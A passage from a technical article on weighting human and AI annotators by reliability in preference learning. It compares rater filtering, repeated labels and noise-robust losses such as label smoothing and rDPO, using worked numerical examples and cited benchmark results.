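where m runs from −1 to 1 and measures how strongly the fitted model agrees with the label. This needs no identities, but it adds as many parameters as there are comparisons. Because the expression is linear in w, maximum likelihood would set w to 1 for every label that agrees with the model and to 0, a complete reversal, for every label that contradicts it. In the example with 15 choices out of 20, the five contradictions would turn into agreements and the estimate would run off to infinity. A penalty on the weights is therefore essential, and it has to do the work that an annotator's other answers do in a per-rater model.

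### Filtering, repeated labels and robust losses

How much can a developer gain by modelling reliability? Suppose raters share the same w, differ only in β, and judge close pairs. Each choice is then a vote whose signal is proportional to β and whose noise is about the same for everyone. The best weights are proportional to β, and counting all votes equally keeps a share of the information equal to

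(mean of β)² / (mean of β²).

The table compares equal weights with a filter, assuming that the developer knows every β exactly.

| Raters | Equal weights | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Half with β = 1, half with β = 0.2 | 69% | 96% (drop the careless half) |
| β spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5 | 92% | 72% (drop the lower half) |
| 90% with β = 1, 10% with β = −1 | 64% | 90% (drop the reversed tenth) |

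Removing a few raters who are much worse than the rest gives nearly all the benefit of weighting raters by reliability. If raters differ only mildly, removing some of them discards good data, and even perfect weights would save just 8% of the comparisons.

In practice, the weights are far from perfect. With 20 comparisons at a known reward gap of 1, the estimate for a rater whose true β is 1 has a standard error of about 0.5. The true β values in the second row have a standard deviation of only 0.29, so the PEBS formula would give each rater's own estimate a weight of 25%. With 200 comparisons per rater, that weight would be 77%. With PRISM's 19 comparisons per person, a developer can spot someone who answers backwards but can't rank the competent raters.

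Repeated labels on the same pairs make it possible to compare annotators without trusting a reward model, and to see which pairs are contested. Reducing these labels to a majority vote loses information. For close pairs, the majority of three equally reliable labels keeps only 75% of the information in the three separate rows. Keeping the rows, with the annotator's identity attached, requires no extra labeling.

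Noise-robust losses need neither rater identities nor repeated labels. Label smoothing treats each comparison as if a small share ε of it had gone the other way. With ε = 0.1, 15 choices out of 20 count as 14, and the estimate drops from 1.10 to 0.85. Even 20 unanimous choices give a finite estimate of 2.20, so label smoothing limits overconfidence much as a prior does. Another method, rDPO, moves the estimate in the opposite direction because it corrects for a known share of flipped labels. If 10% of labels are flipped, the 15 observed choices imply 16.25 without the flips, and the estimate rises from 1.10 to 1.47.

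In Cao and colleagues' tests, label smoothing beat their reliability model on length-controlled win rate in two of eight combinations of base model and training method. With DPO on Mistral, the reliability model reached 35.5% at its best setting, compared with 30.1% for Hölder-DPO, which ignores extreme outliers, 29.7% for label smoothing and 28.1% for rDPO.

For most preference datasets, it is sensible to first remove raters who fail questions with known answers, then keep every label separate and use a robust loss. A reliability model is worth its extra parameters when the dataset identifies who gave each label, has at least about a hundred labels per rater, and includes raters of very different quality. None of these methods removes a bias that the raters share.

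### AI judges as raters

Language models and reward models now supply many of the preference labels. A reward model that always prefers the answer with the higher score has an infinite β, so its choices can't be used to estimate the size of the gap between two scores. A language model that samples its verdicts has a finite β, which a developer can estimate precisely because the model's identity is always known and extra labels are easy to collect.

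A rater with knowledgeability λ adds at most λ² to the precision of θ, however many pairs it labels. An AI judge with λ = 2 can therefore add as much precision as four people with λ = 1. Adding more judges helps only if their errors are independent, which is doubtful for models trained on similar data. Such models could agree because they share a mistake, so the committee of AI models in *E3mo-Bench* needed human ratings to make its weights meaningful.

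The same doubt applies to the results, because the win rates for MaPPO and both annotator models came from AI judges, which may reward length, confidence or a familiar style. Length-controlled scores correct for the first of these. Cao and colleagues repeated their MultiPref evaluation with a different judge and found that the gains held, so a bias specific to one judge doesn't explain them, though a bias shared by both still could. They also used GPT-4o's labels as the truth when testing whether their method recovers known reliabilities. Lan and colleagues leave human evaluation to future work.
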